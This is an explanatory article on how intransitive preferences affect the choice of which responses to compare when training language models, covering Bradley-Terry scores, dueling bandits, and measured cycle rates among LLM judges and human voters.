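# Choosing which responses to compare when preferences are intransitive

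## What does it mean to choose which responses to compare?

Developers train and rank large language models (LLMs) partly by using comparisons. A judge, who may be a person or another LLM, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of fitting an LLM to people's preferences, developers use many thousands of these picks to train a reward model, a network that learns to score responses. They then train the LLM to write responses that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the LLM on the picks themselves. Both methods use comparisons because absolute grades are hard to get. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018) point out in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* that in many applications it is hard to rate an option's quality on a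 numerical scale. Comparisons also cost money, so someone has to choose which responses to compare.

In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), 30 open-weight LLMs answered every prompt, which gave 435 possible pairs of responses per prompt. An LLM judge compared only one of those pairs, and the researchers tried several ways of choosing it. One method chose the pair whose outcome the current reward model could predict least precisely. Another drew two plausible sets of scores for the responses and took the top response from each, so the judge mostly saw two strong candidates. A third, which the researchers introduced, paired a response that was probably among the best with one that was probably among the worst.

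The methods pick different pairs because they have different goals. To map the judge's preferences, a method should compare pairs where the uncertainty is greatest. To find the best response, it should compare the strongest contenders. Comparing a probable winner with a probable loser helps little with either goal because the result is easy to predict, but it gives a trainer a pair with a clear contrast. Melikidze and colleagues trained on such pairs and matched or beat the usual ways of building preference datasets with as little as one-sixth of the annotations. However, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reports little or no gain over random pairs in online DPO, where the LLM being trained writes the candidates itself, although the experiments covered only one active method.

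Which pair of responses to compare next depends on the *target*, the definition of the winner that the comparisons are meant to find. The *query rule* is the procedure that picks the next pair, and a rule that is good for one target can be useless for another.

### The preference matrix and the price of a comparison

The outcome of a comparison is random. For any two responses i and j, let q(i,j) be the probability that the judge prefers i to j. The table of all these probabilities is the *preference matrix*. Since one of the two responses must win, q(j,i) equals 1 − q(i,j), so 30 responses leave 435 separate probabilities to learn. Ties change little, and one common treatment gives each response half a point. The randomness may come from one judge who answers differently on different days, or from drawing a new judge each time from a pool whose members disagree. The matrix looks the same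 in both cases.

The *gap* of a pair is q(i,j) minus one half. Its sign determines which response wins in the long run, and its size determines how many comparisons it takes to find out. After n comparisons of the same pair, the observed share of wins typically differs from the true probability by about 1/(2√n), which is five percentage points when n is 100. So 100 comparisons will usually identify the preferred response if the judge prefers it 60% of the time, a gap of ten points, but they can't do so reliably if the judge prefers it 51% of the time, a gap of one point. The number of comparisons needed grows as one over the gap squared, so a gap one tenth the size takes a hundred times as many.

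The standard Hoeffding bound guarantees that counting wins has at most a 5% risk of naming the wrong winner after about 150 comparisons for the 60–40 pair and about 15,000 for the 51–49 pair. For the same risk, a lower bound that Xing (2026) proves in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* implies that every method needs at least 20 comparisons for the first pair and about 2,000 for the second.

A few close pairs can therefore use up most of a budget. Whether they are worth the votes depends on the target, because someone looking for the best of 30 responses doesn't need to know which of the two worst is worse. It also depends on why the votes are close. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the responses are about equally good from those that are hard because a large difference is easy to miss, as when a fluent answer contains a subtle falsehood and a plainer one is correct.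 Both kinds can split votes nearly 50–50. In the second case, a thousand more hurried votes will show which response hurried voters prefer, but that may not be what the comparison was meant to find out.

### Scores, loops and the part that scores cannot explain

Almost nobody estimates all the entries of a preference matrix separately. The usual shortcut is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each response i a single score r(i) and derives every probability from a difference of scores:

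q(i,j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(i) − r(j)))).

The formula is simpler in terms of log-odds. The log-odds of a comparison are log[q(i,j) / (1 − q(i,j))]. They are zero for an even split and positive if the judge favours i. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they equal r(i) − r(j). The model replaces 435 probabilities with 30 scores, and comparisons of A with B and of B with C also provide information about A against C.

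The price is an assumption about loops. Go from A to B, from B to C and back to A, adding up the log-odds on the way:

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0.

Every score appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum is zero whatever the scores are. If the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each more than half the time, the preferences form a *cycle*. All three log-odds are then positive, so their sum cannot be zero and no set of scores can reproduce the judge's preferences. A larger reward model does not help if it still produces one number per response. Conversely, Xing shows that if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of compared pairs, some set of scores fits them exactly. When the data cover all pairs, checking the loops of three is enough, a known result that Singh and Davidov (2026) use in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons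 data*.

When the condition fails, we can still measure how much of the data scores explain. Any set of log-odds splits in exactly one way into a part that comes from scores and a *cyclic part* that is orthogonal to it, meaning that no adjustment of the scores can account for any of it. For three responses with all pairs weighted equally, the cyclic part on each pair is the sum of the log-odds around the loop divided by three, taken in the same direction around the loop, and the remainder is the score part.

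If a judge prefers A to B 60% of the time and B to C 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1 in both comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model then predicts odds of 2.25 to 1 for A over C, or about 69%. The size of the cyclic part depends on how often the judge actually prefers A to C.

| Judge prefers A to C | Sum around the loop | Score part (A–B, B–C, A–C) | Cyclic part on each pair | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
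| 69% | 0 | 0.41, 0.41, 0.81 | 0 | Scores fit exactly |
| 55% | 0.61 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.40 | 0.20 | A still wins, but by too little |
| 40% | 1.22 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.41 | Full cycle |

The bottom row shows *hard intransitivity*, where the judge's preferences form a cycle. Its score part is zero, so the best-fitting scores rate the three responses as equal even though the judge has a clear preference within every pair. The middle row shows *soft intransitivity*, where the directions of the preferences agree with the ranking A, B, C, but no set of scores can reproduce their strengths. "Intransitive" on its own normally means the hard case.

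Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) report a soft case from practice in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They had GPT-4-Turbo judge the responses of 20 LLMs, including its own. GPT-4-Turbo's responses tied with GPT-4o's, at a win rate of 0.50, and GPT-4o's beat Claude 3 Opus's at a rate of 0.68. GPT-4-Turbo's should then have beaten Claude 3 Opus's at the same rate, but the observed rate was 0.72. Human votes have a cyclic part too. Xing found one larger than sampling noise would produce in data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare the answers of two LLMs.

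Singh and Davidov treat having a cyclic part and having a cycle as separate properties, because a cyclic part is necessary for a cycle but not sufficient. In the table, the log-odds of A over C are the score difference between them minus the cyclic part, so the preference reverses only when the cyclic part is larger than the score difference. Hard cycles should therefore occur mostly among responses of similar quality, where score differences are small. These pairs also take the most comparisons to resolve.

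### Where cycles come from

The least interesting source of cycles is random error. Maas, Bezembinder and Wakker (1995), in *On solving intransitivities in repeated pairwise choices*, note that judging three objects once per pair has eight possible results, two of which are circular. A judge who tosses a coin for each pair will therefore produce a cycle one time in four. Weak preferences lower this rate only slightly. The judge in the top row of the table has perfectly consistent preferences, at 60%, 60% and 69%, but would still give circular answers about 22% of the time if asked once about each pair. These cycles are in the answers, not in the preference matrix, so repeating each comparison enough times removes them.

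Repeating a comparison does not remove every error. LLM judges are prone to *position bias*, a tendency to favour a response because of its position in the prompt, and repeating the question with the responses in the same order leaves that bias in place. Xu and colleagues found more intransitivity where position bias was stronger. They also found cycles on prompts where swapping the order of the responses changed none of GPT-4-Turbo's preferences, so position bias cannot be the whole explanation. They attribute the rest to the judge's latent comparison criteria.

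The second source of cycles is a single judge who applies different criteria to different pairs. Suppose response A has two factual errors and reads very well, B has one error and reads fairly well, and C has no errors but is hard to read. The judge ignores a difference of one error and goes by style, but puts accuracy first when the difference is two. The judge will then prefer A to B and B to C on style, and C to A on accuracy. Each choice is defensible, and if the judge always answers the same way, more data will only confirm the cycle. Xing describes a related mechanism in which the judge has a single consistent standard but attends more closely to some pairs than to others. This unequal attention distorts the strengths of the preferences, which alone can give the log-odds a cyclic part. Researchers dispute how often individuals have circular preferences. *Transitivity of preferences*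 (2011) re-examined data from more than 20 studies and concluded that unambiguous evidence of them was lacking.

Cycles among groups need no such evidence, because they can arise when every member is entirely consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet published the classic example in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) works through it. Three voters rank three alternatives:

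- Voter 1: A, then B, then C
- Voter 2: B, then C, then A
- Voter 3: C, then A, then B

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Whichever alternative is chosen, two of the three voters would rather have the same other one. If a developer draws one of these voters at random for each comparison, the preference matrix has q(A,B), q(B,C) and q(C,A) all equal to two-thirds. These probabilities are far enough from one-half to be learned from few comparisons, but learning them does not produce a best response. Pools of annotators are groups of this sort. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) makes the same point about the users of a search engine, whose combined preferences need not be transitive even if each user's are.

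### The dueling bandit and its two aims

The *dueling bandit* problem formalizes the choice of which pair to compare next. It is named after the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines, or arms, with unknown payouts. In the dueling version, the learner picks two arms at a time and sees only which one won. Here the arms are responses, and the learner is whoever runs the query rule. After each comparison, the learner updates the estimates of q(i,j), usually with a confidence interval around each. Once the whole interval for a pair lies above or below one half, the learner can treat that pair as settled.

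One aim is *identification*, which means naming the winner, with a small stated chance of error, after as few comparisons as possible. Every comparison counts the same, however bad its responses, so this aim suits a company that pays annotators by the item. The other aim is to keep *regret* low, where regret is the total loss from showing responses worse than the target while learning. This suits a live product, because its users have to read the responses the learner shows them.

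The usual measure of regret for a comparison is the average of two gaps, one for each response shown. Each gap is the amount by which the best response's probability of beating that response exceeds one half. Suppose A is best, preferred to B 60% of the time and to C 90% of the time. Comparing B with C adds the average of 0.1 and 0.4, which is 0.25, while comparing A with B adds 0.05. Comparing A with itself adds no regret and gives no information. A learner that aims to minimise regret should end up making this comparison, whereas one that aims to identify the winner would simply stop. The two aims are still closely related. Many algorithms first identify a winner and then show it for the rest of the run. Busa-Fekete and colleagues note that, since no single comparison can add more than a fixed amount of regret, a method that identifies the winner quickly also keeps regret down.

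Both aims depend on there being a best response, either to identify or to measure against. Condorcet's voters show what goes wrong without one. Suppose A is the standard. C beats A two times in three, so the gap of A over C is minus one-sixth, and a learner that always compared C with itself would accumulate negative regret, as if it were doing better than the best response. Using B or C as the standard causes the same problem. The learner needs a definition of the winner that still applies when preferences form a cycle. Of the four main candidates, the Condorcet winner does not exist in this example, while the Copeland, Borda and von Neumann winners exist for every preference matrix, though not always as a single response.

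## How often do LLM judges' preferences form cycles?

Whether training needs a definition of the winner that works in a cycle depends on how common cycles are. Published rates for LLM judges range from zero to 91%, mostly because researchers counted different things. Some reported a percentage of *triples* (sets of three responses to the same prompt), while others reported a percentage of prompts or individual responses. They also differed in how they treated ties and verdicts that change when the two responses swap places. Where the data can be counted the same way, full cycles make up between zero and about 6% of triples, compared with 25% for a judge who tossed a coin for every pair.

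### A few cyclic triples, many affected prompts

*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) gives the simplest count, using 30 articles from SummEval, a benchmark of machine-written news summaries with human ratings. Each article had eight summaries, which make 28 pairs and 56 triples. Four LLMs (GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and Mistral-Small-3.1) judged every pair three times on each of four criteria: coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. On average, between 0.8% and 4.1% of an article's triples were cyclic, depending on the judge and the criterion.

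Cycles are much more common when the same verdicts are counted by article, with between 33% and 67% of articles containing at least one. This can happen even when few triples are cyclic, because each article has 56 triples. If every triple had a 1.4% chance of being cyclic, independently of the others, 55% of articles would contain a cycle. GPT-4o-mini's coherence verdicts had that rate, and 47% of articles contained a cycle. Llama-3.1-70B's coherence verdicts were consistent on more than 99% of triples. The 13 or 14 cyclic triples, out of 1,680, were spread across ten articles, with at most two in each, so a third of the articles contained a cycle.

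By contrast, Mistral-Small-3.1's cycles on coherence were concentrated in some of the articles. Overall, 4.1% of triples were cyclic. If the cycles fell independently, about 90% of articles would contain at least one, but only half did. In the worst article, 17 of the 56 triples were cyclic. Eight summaries can produce at most 20 cyclic triples, and random verdicts would produce 14 on average. The verdicts for that article therefore contain hardly any ranking, and whichever summary a developer picked as the best would be close to arbitrary.

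The number of cyclic triples is also a poor guide to the number of odd verdicts. Suppose a judge ranks eight responses consistently, except that the last beats the first. That verdict creates six cycles, one for each response in between. If the judge instead reverses a verdict between two neighbours in the ranking, the result is just a different ranking, with no cycles. Cycle counts therefore give a lot of weight to upsets between responses far apart in the ranking and can miss errors between neighbours.

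Gupta and Kumar's rates also include any position bias the judges had. The 40,320 calls in the pairwise experiment come to exactly three per pair for each judge and criterion, which leaves none for showing the two summaries in reverse order. Position bias could raise or lower the rate of cycles, depending on how the summaries were ordered. A judge that always picks the summary shown first will produce no cycles if every pair follows the same fixed order of systems, but will produce as many as choosing by coin flip if the order within each pair is random.

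### Ties that count as cycles

Xu and colleagues had the judge compare every pair of responses in both orders, twice each, and averaged the probabilities it gave to the two responses. Their prompts came from AlpacaEval, a set of 805 varied instructions. For the main measurement they chose four sets of three LLMs, ranging from three that differed clearly in strength to three that were close. Each LLM gave one response per prompt, so each prompt produced one triple per set, and the percentages of prompts below are also percentages of triples. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, preferences were non-transitive on 4.0% of prompts when the three LLMs were far apart in strength and on 8.5% when they were close. With GPT-3.5-Turbo the rate was between 21% and 23% for all four sets.

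These percentages include much more than cycles. Xu and colleagues treated any probability between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie and counted 14 patterns of wins, losses and ties as violations, only two of which are full cycles. In one of the others, A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. A judge that misses small differences will produce this pattern, since two differences too small to detect can add up to one that is large enough. Such a judge may well have a consistent ranking.

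Xu and colleagues also report the rates without the tie band, when in practice the only violations left are full cycles. The rates fall to between 0.25% and 2.9% for GPT-4-Turbo and between 0.25% and 2.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the large gap between the two judges disappears. GPT-3.5-Turbo changed at least one of its three verdicts on more than 96% of prompts when the responses swapped places. Averaging two opposite verdicts gives a probability near one half, which the tie band turns into a tie, so most of this judge's violations involved ties.

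Xu and colleagues suspect that other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer responses, determine GPT-3.5-Turbo's remaining preferences after the averaging. Such biases can make a judge more consistent. A judge that always picks the longer response will never produce a cycle, even if the longer responses are bad. A low cycle rate is therefore weak evidence that a judge is good.

The highest published figures have a similar explanation. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 67.96% "non-transitivity" for Qwen2.5-Max and 81.51% for the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each judge compared seven responses to every AlpacaEval prompt, seeing each pair in both orders. For each prompt, the researchers drew a graph with an arrow from the loser to the winner if the judge preferred the same response in both orders, and arrows both ways if the verdict flipped with the order. They then looked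 for groups of three or more responses in which every response can be reached from every other by following the arrows, excluding groups whose arrows all run both ways. Each percentage is the share of responses in such groups, averaged over five subsets of the prompts. When the judges could also declare a tie, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 90.71% on one subset.

A group can qualify without containing a cycle. Suppose Qwen2.5-Max ranks seven responses consistently in both orders, except that its verdict on the first against the last flips when their order is swapped. Arrows already lead from the seventh response up to the first, and the two-way arrow between them adds a path back down. This one unstable verdict out of 21 joins all seven responses into a single group, so the prompt scores 100%, although no three of the responses form a full cycle. The measure helps find prompts on which a judge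 gives no clear ranking, but none of these figures is a cycle rate.

Something similar probably happened in *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which tested a panel of eight small open-weight judges. On Topical-Chat, a benchmark with six candidate replies to each dialogue, the paper reports an average cycle rate of 44% when the judges compared how engaging the replies were. Six replies make 20 triples, and at most eight of those can be full cycles, so the rate could not exceed 40% under strict counting. Most likely, a pair whose verdict flipped with the order of the replies was counted as a win for both.

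### When doubtful triples drop out

By contrast, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, looked for cycles only where every verdict was stable. Four LLMs summarised 200 science articles from the Guardian. The researchers held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, because judges otherwise tended to favour the longer one. Each article's four summaries form four triples, making 800 in all. Four judges (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-OSS-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1) compared every pair in both orders. They did this once with the article before the summaries in the prompt and once with it after them.

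The judges had to choose a winner, and on 24% to 53% of pairs their choice changed with the order of the responses. The count of cycles therefore includes only stable triples, those for which the judge chose the same winner in both orders for all three pairs. Depending on the judge and the layout, between 117 and 365 of the 800 triples were stable. At most 1.7% of the stable triples were cyclic in any combination of judge and layout, and four of the eight combinations had no cycles. Across all eight, 13 of the 2,032 stable triples were cyclic.

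That rate is very low, but the selection of triples favours a low rate. Zarei and colleagues excluded every triple with an unstable verdict, and those are presumably the ones in which the judge had most trouble telling the summaries apart. DeepSeek-V3.1 with the article first lost the most triples, 85%. The remaining 117 contained no cycles, but Zarei and colleagues note that a true rate of about 2.5% could still produce that result. Dividing each combination's cycles by all 800 triples gives rates of at most 0.75%, but these are lower bounds because they count every unstable triple as consistent.

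Leaving triples out can also raise the rate. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) tested three LLM judges on long answers to questions, taking the majority of three verdicts for each pair. They report cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4-Scout and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5-flash. They do not give the number of triples, and they describe some as not testable. For example, if the judge prefers B to both A and C, no verdict on A against C can complete a cycle.

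Excluding such triples greatly raises the measured rate of cycles. In a cyclic triple, the first two verdicts always form a chain, such as A over B and B over C. In a consistent triple, they do so only when B ranks in the middle, which happens one time in three because the labels are arbitrary. Dropping every triple without a chain therefore removes two-thirds of the consistent triples and none of the cyclic ones. If Jahan and colleagues did this throughout, their three rates correspond to about 1.6%, 4.4% and 5.7% of all triples, close to what Gupta and Kumar found. The same exclusion would raise the rate for a judge that chose at random from 25% to 50%.

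The table compares the results. Its last column gives full cycles as a share of all triples, where this can be calculated.

| Source | Judges | What the published rate is a share of | Published rate | Full cycles among all triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Kumar | Four LLMs | Triples, each pair shown in one order | 0.8–4.1% | 0.8–4.1% |
| Gupta and Kumar | Same | Articles with at least one cycle | 33–67% | 0.8–4.1% |
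| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Prompts, with patterns of ties included | 4.0–8.5% | 0.25–2.9% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Same | 21–23% | 0.25–2.0% |
| Zarei and colleagues | Four LLMs | Triples with three stable verdicts | 0–1.7% | At least 0–0.75% |
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama-4-Scout, Gemini-2.5-flash | Apparently, triples whose first two verdicts form a chain | 4.7%, 12.2%, 15.3% | About 1.6%, 4.4%, 5.7% |
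| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Max, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Responses in a group joined by arrows | 68%, 82% | Unknown |
| Qian and colleagues | Eight small LLMs | Triples, probably with flipped verdicts included | 44% (engagingness) | Unknown |

### Close responses, position bias and weak judges

GPT-4-Turbo's results support the expectation that hard cycles occur mostly among responses of similar quality. Without the tie band, it produced full cycles on 2 of the 805 prompts when the three LLMs were far apart in strength and on 23 when all three were close. Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis for every set of three LLMs from their 20 and again found the most violations where the win rates were most similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo did not show this pattern.

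The win rates describe LLMs, however, and two LLMs that are equally good on average can give very unequal answers to a particular prompt. Evidence about individual responses is weaker. Zarei and colleagues used text embeddings, which represent a text as a list of numbers, to measure how similar the two summaries in each pair were in wording and meaning. The average similarity was 0.876 for pairs whose verdict flipped and 0.868 for pairs with a stable verdict, a difference too small to predict which verdicts would flip. This result does not refute the link between similar quality and flipped verdicts, because summaries with similar wording can differ in quality, and all of these summaries were alike to begin with.

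Gupta and Kumar's comparison of criteria also gave mixed results. The systems in SummEval all write fluently, so differences in fluency are small and cycles on that criterion should be common. The cyclic share was higher on fluency than on coherence for Llama-3.1-70B (3.3% versus 0.8%) and GPT-4o-mini (2.6% versus 1.4%). For Qwen-2.5-72B the two shares were almost equal, and Mistral-Small-3.1 had slightly more cycles on coherence.

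Position bias is more strongly associated with cycles. For the three close LLMs, swapping the order of the responses changed at least one of GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts on 588 prompts and none on the other 217. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed a full cycle on 22 of the 588 prompts (3.7%) and one of the 217 (0.5%). So for this set of LLMs, only one prompt is evidence that GPT-4-Turbo has cyclic preferences apart from position bias. In Jahan and colleagues' experiment, the two judges with the most cycles also lost about two percentage points of accuracy when the answers were swapped, while GPT-4o's accuracy hardly changed.

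These figures do not show that position bias causes the cycles, because both could arise when responses are hard to tell apart. The order of such responses in the prompt can easily decide the verdict, and the true preferences among them may also be more prone to form a cycle. One of Xu and colleagues' experiments suggests that cycles can become more common even as position bias falls. When they told GPT-4-Turbo to reason in writing before choosing, the number of prompts with three stable verdicts rose from 217 to 301, which indicates less position bias. But violations counted without the tie band rose from 23 to 47, or 5.8% of prompts, and 46 of the 47 were on prompts where the order still mattered.

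Zarei and colleagues found a similarly surprising result. GPT-OSS-120b changed its verdicts with the order on about a quarter of pairs, less often than any other judge, but it produced 10 of the 13 cycles despite supplying only about a third of the stable triples. A plausible reason is that it gave stable verdicts on close pairs where the other judges' verdicts changed with the order. Difficult triples would then be counted for GPT-OSS-120b but excluded for the other judges. If so, a judge can show more cycles because it has more definite preferences.

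Position bias depends on the prompt as well as the judge. In seven of Zarei and colleagues' eight combinations, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. When the article came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first summary in both orders on 52% of pairs. When the article came last, it did so on 7%, and it picked the second summary in both orders on 26%. Moving the article raised the number of stable triples from 117 to 274. A cycle rate therefore applies to a judge with a particular prompt layout.

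It is harder to say whether weak judges form more cycles. The comparison of GPT-4-Turbo with GPT-3.5-Turbo depends on how one counts ties. Qian and colleagues provide better evidence that weak judges do, using eight judges with about 3 to 9 billion parameters. They extended the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a score, to also give each judge a reliability, and estimated both from the judges' comparisons without human labels. Judges with higher estimated reliability had fewer cycles, with a correlation of 0.90 on SummEval and 0.93 on Topical-Chat.

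Part of that correlation is built into the method. The model assigns a judge low reliability when no set of scores can account for the judge's preferences, and cycles are one reason why scores fail. Reliability also predicted agreement with human rankings, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.67, which is more informative. These estimates are rough because there were only eight judges. Among somewhat stronger judges, the relation seems looser. GPT-4o, Llama-4-Scout and Gemini-2.5-flash all agreed with people on 68% to 69% of Jahan and colleagues' comparisons, although Gemini-2.5-flash's preferences formed cycles about three times as often as GPT-4o's.

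Yu and colleagues suggest that LLM judges' preferences form cycles either because the differences between responses are too small for the judge to notice or because the responses have conflicting strengths, such as one being more rigorous and another more vivid. They argue for both reasons by analogy with human judgment and do not measure how many cycles come from each. The proportions matter when choosing which responses to compare, because repeating a comparison cannot remove a cycle that comes from conflicting strengths.

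### Averages over prompts and newer judges

Cycles are even rarer in comparisons between whole LLMs. Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the AlpacaEval prompts to compare every pair of the 20 LLMs, and none of the 1,140 triples was cyclic. When they called GPT-4-Turbo only once per prompt, with the responses in random order, cycles were still rare, but Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B-Chat.

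Averaging has this effect because the consistent preferences on most prompts outweigh the few cycles. Someone ranking LLMs can therefore largely ignore full cycles, though softer inconsistencies still made the ranking depend on which LLM served as the baseline. When someone is collecting training data, however, each comparison is between responses to one prompt, so a cycle on that prompt remains in the data whatever the judge prefers on the others. A developer who pairs strong responses with each other to find the best one is making the kind of comparison in which GPT-4-Turbo's cycles were most frequent.

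The LLM judges in these measurements are all well behind the frontier models of late 2026. GPT-3.5-Turbo and the GPT-4-Turbo version that Xu and colleagues used date from 2023, and many of the others are from 2024. The newest are from 2025, including GPT-5-mini, which Zarei and colleagues ran with minimal reasoning. It isn't clear whether a stronger judge's preferences would form cycles more or less often. It might flip its verdicts less often and so avoid the cycles associated with position bias. But it might also reach firm verdicts on close pairs that earlier judges could not separate, as GPT-OSS-120b apparently did, and some of those verdicts could form cycles that repeating the comparisons would not remove.

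## How often do human preferences form cycles?

Cycles are harder to count in people's preferences than in those of LLM judges, because few people will compare every pair in a set of responses many times. The evidence comes instead from psychology experiments, elections and votes on Chatbot Arena. In one questionnaire, individuals were inconsistent on about 4% of triples, and psychologists disagree about how much of this inconsistency is error. Majority preferences form cycles even less often, at least in large electorates. None of this evidence comes from groups of people comparing several responses to the same prompt, which is the case that matters most for training.

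### Individuals

The best-known evidence that one person can have cyclic preferences is an experiment Amos Tversky published in 1969. He offered students five gambles. The first paid $5.00 with a 7 in 24 chance of winning. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less than the one before, but the chance of winning was 1/24 higher, so the last paid $4.00 with an 11 in 24 chance. The students saw the prize as a number and the chance as a shaded part of a wheel, which made small differences in chance hard to notice. Tversky expected them to choose the larger prize when they compared neighbouring gambles and the better chance when they compared the first with the last. Anyone who chooses this way prefers the first gamble to the second, the second to the third and so on, but the last to the first.

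Most of the eight students in the main experiment followed this pattern over 20 repetitions of each pair. However, Tversky had picked those eight out of 18 because their choices in a trial session tended to form cycles, and he had designed the gambles to produce cycles. The experiment therefore shows that cycles can occur, but not how often they do. Later researchers have also used options that are likely to produce cycles. In *Transitivity in health utility measurement*, 98 students chose between health prospects that differed in the risk of immediate death, the years of life gained and the days of migraine per week. The researchers set these values so that anyone who always chose the prospect that was better on at least two of the three would form a cycle.

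Tversky counted a person's preferences as intransitive if the preference matrix estimated from the repeated choices contained a cycle. In *Transitivity of preferences*, the 2011 re-examination of more than 20 studies, Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober used a different criterion, which allows for people who change their minds. On each occasion the person has a consistent ranking, but it may not be the same ranking as last time. Any one ranking of A, B and C agrees with at most two of the three preferences that make up a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A). Averaged over many occasions, this means that

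q(A,B) + q(B,C) + q(C,A) ≤ 2.

If a person makes each of the three choices in a cycle 60% of the time, the matrix contains a cycle, but the probabilities sum to only 1.8, so a ranking that changes but is always transitive can explain them. At 80% they sum to 2.4, which is above the maximum of 2 that any mixture of transitive rankings can produce. By this criterion, variable choice could explain most of the apparent violations of transitivity in the earlier studies.

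The choice of criterion can change who counts as intransitive. *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, by Kalenscher and colleagues, used an index to identify intransitive participants. In a commentary, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) argued that this index had no basis in a model of how people choose. They reclassified the participants from the original data, using both the changing-ranking criterion and the one based on the preference matrix.

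A developer choosing which responses to compare has to work from the matrix of pairwise preference rates, whatever produced it. An annotator whose ranking changes from day to day can produce a cycle in that matrix even if each day's ranking is transitive, just as Condorcet's three voters do as a group. Such an annotator may not be irrational, but if they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A 60% of the time each, none of the three responses is best.

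More recent work concludes that some individuals do have cyclic preferences. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) used response times as well as choices to separate preferences from noise. People usually take longer over close choices, so response times give some idea of how clear a choice was. In data that Xing analysed, 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied their method to two datasets and found that a substantial proportion of the violations of transitivity could not be explained by noise around a consistent ranking. This contradicts the 2011 conclusion, although these violations may still be a small proportion of all choices.

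*Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research* gives an idea of how common violations are when the options aren't designed to provoke them. In the study, 94 university students compared their own motives in pairs and could call two motives equally important. On average, 4% of a student's triples were inconsistent, and about 60% of the students had none. Because ties were allowed, 14 of the 27 possible patterns for a triple counted as inconsistent. Xu and colleagues counted the same 14 patterns for GPT-4-Turbo and found rates of 4.0% to 8.5%. The students were thus about as consistent as that judge at its best, although they were comparing their own motives and not pieces of text.

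Inconsistency also varied widely between people. One student's answers were inconsistent on 55% of triples, slightly more than the 52% expected from someone who picked among the three answers at random. Each student answered only once, so slips cannot be distinguished from stable cycles. The rate of full cycles must also be lower than 4% if any of the inconsistencies involved ties.

### Votes on Chatbot Arena

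Combining many people's votes can produce cycles even if each voter is consistent. Xing looked for signs of such cycles in 57,477 comparisons of 64 LLMs on Chatbot Arena. Xing dropped ties (31% of the comparisons), kept the pairs of LLMs with at least 100 decisive votes, and then took the largest group of LLMs connected by these pairs. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 LLMs.

Xing then fitted the best Bradley-Terry scores and measured the cyclic part of the log-odds, the part that no scores can explain. It made up 4.2% of the vote-weighted total of squared log-odds. Some of that is bound to be sampling noise. When Xing simulated votes from the fitted scores 2,000 times, the cyclic share averaged 2.5% and was at least 4.2% in fewer than 1% of the simulations (p = 0.008), so scores alone probably do not explain the votes.

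They come very close, though. The best scores lost 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, and Xing estimates that without sampling noise the loss would be only about 0.0013 bits. For a nearly even pair, a loss of 0.0013 bits means the prediction is off by about two percentage points. An error of that size can reverse the predicted winner only when two LLMs are almost equally popular.

The 4.2% doesn't measure how often cycles occur, because preferences can have a cyclic part without containing a single full cycle. The data are also poorly suited to counting cycles. The 74 pairs are 15% of the 496 possible among 32 LLMs, and a triple can be checked for a cycle only if all three of its pairs are included. The average pair had about 200 votes, which is enough to establish a 60–40 preference, but a 52–48 preference needs 25 times as many votes as a 60–40 one.

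The result also depends somewhat on how Xing handled the data. The cyclic share remained significant when the minimum number of votes per pair was 50 (p = 0.046) or 200 (p = 0.008). The evidence weakened to p = 0.06 when ties counted as half a win for each side, and disappeared when sparsely compared pairs were also included. The cyclic share was largest for coding prompts, at 8.1% against 4.5% expected from noise, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.088). Creative prompts had a share of 4.1% against 2.9% expected, and mathematical prompts showed no excess. Xing had predicted more cyclic structure where answers are harder to evaluate, but the samples were too small to confirm the pattern.

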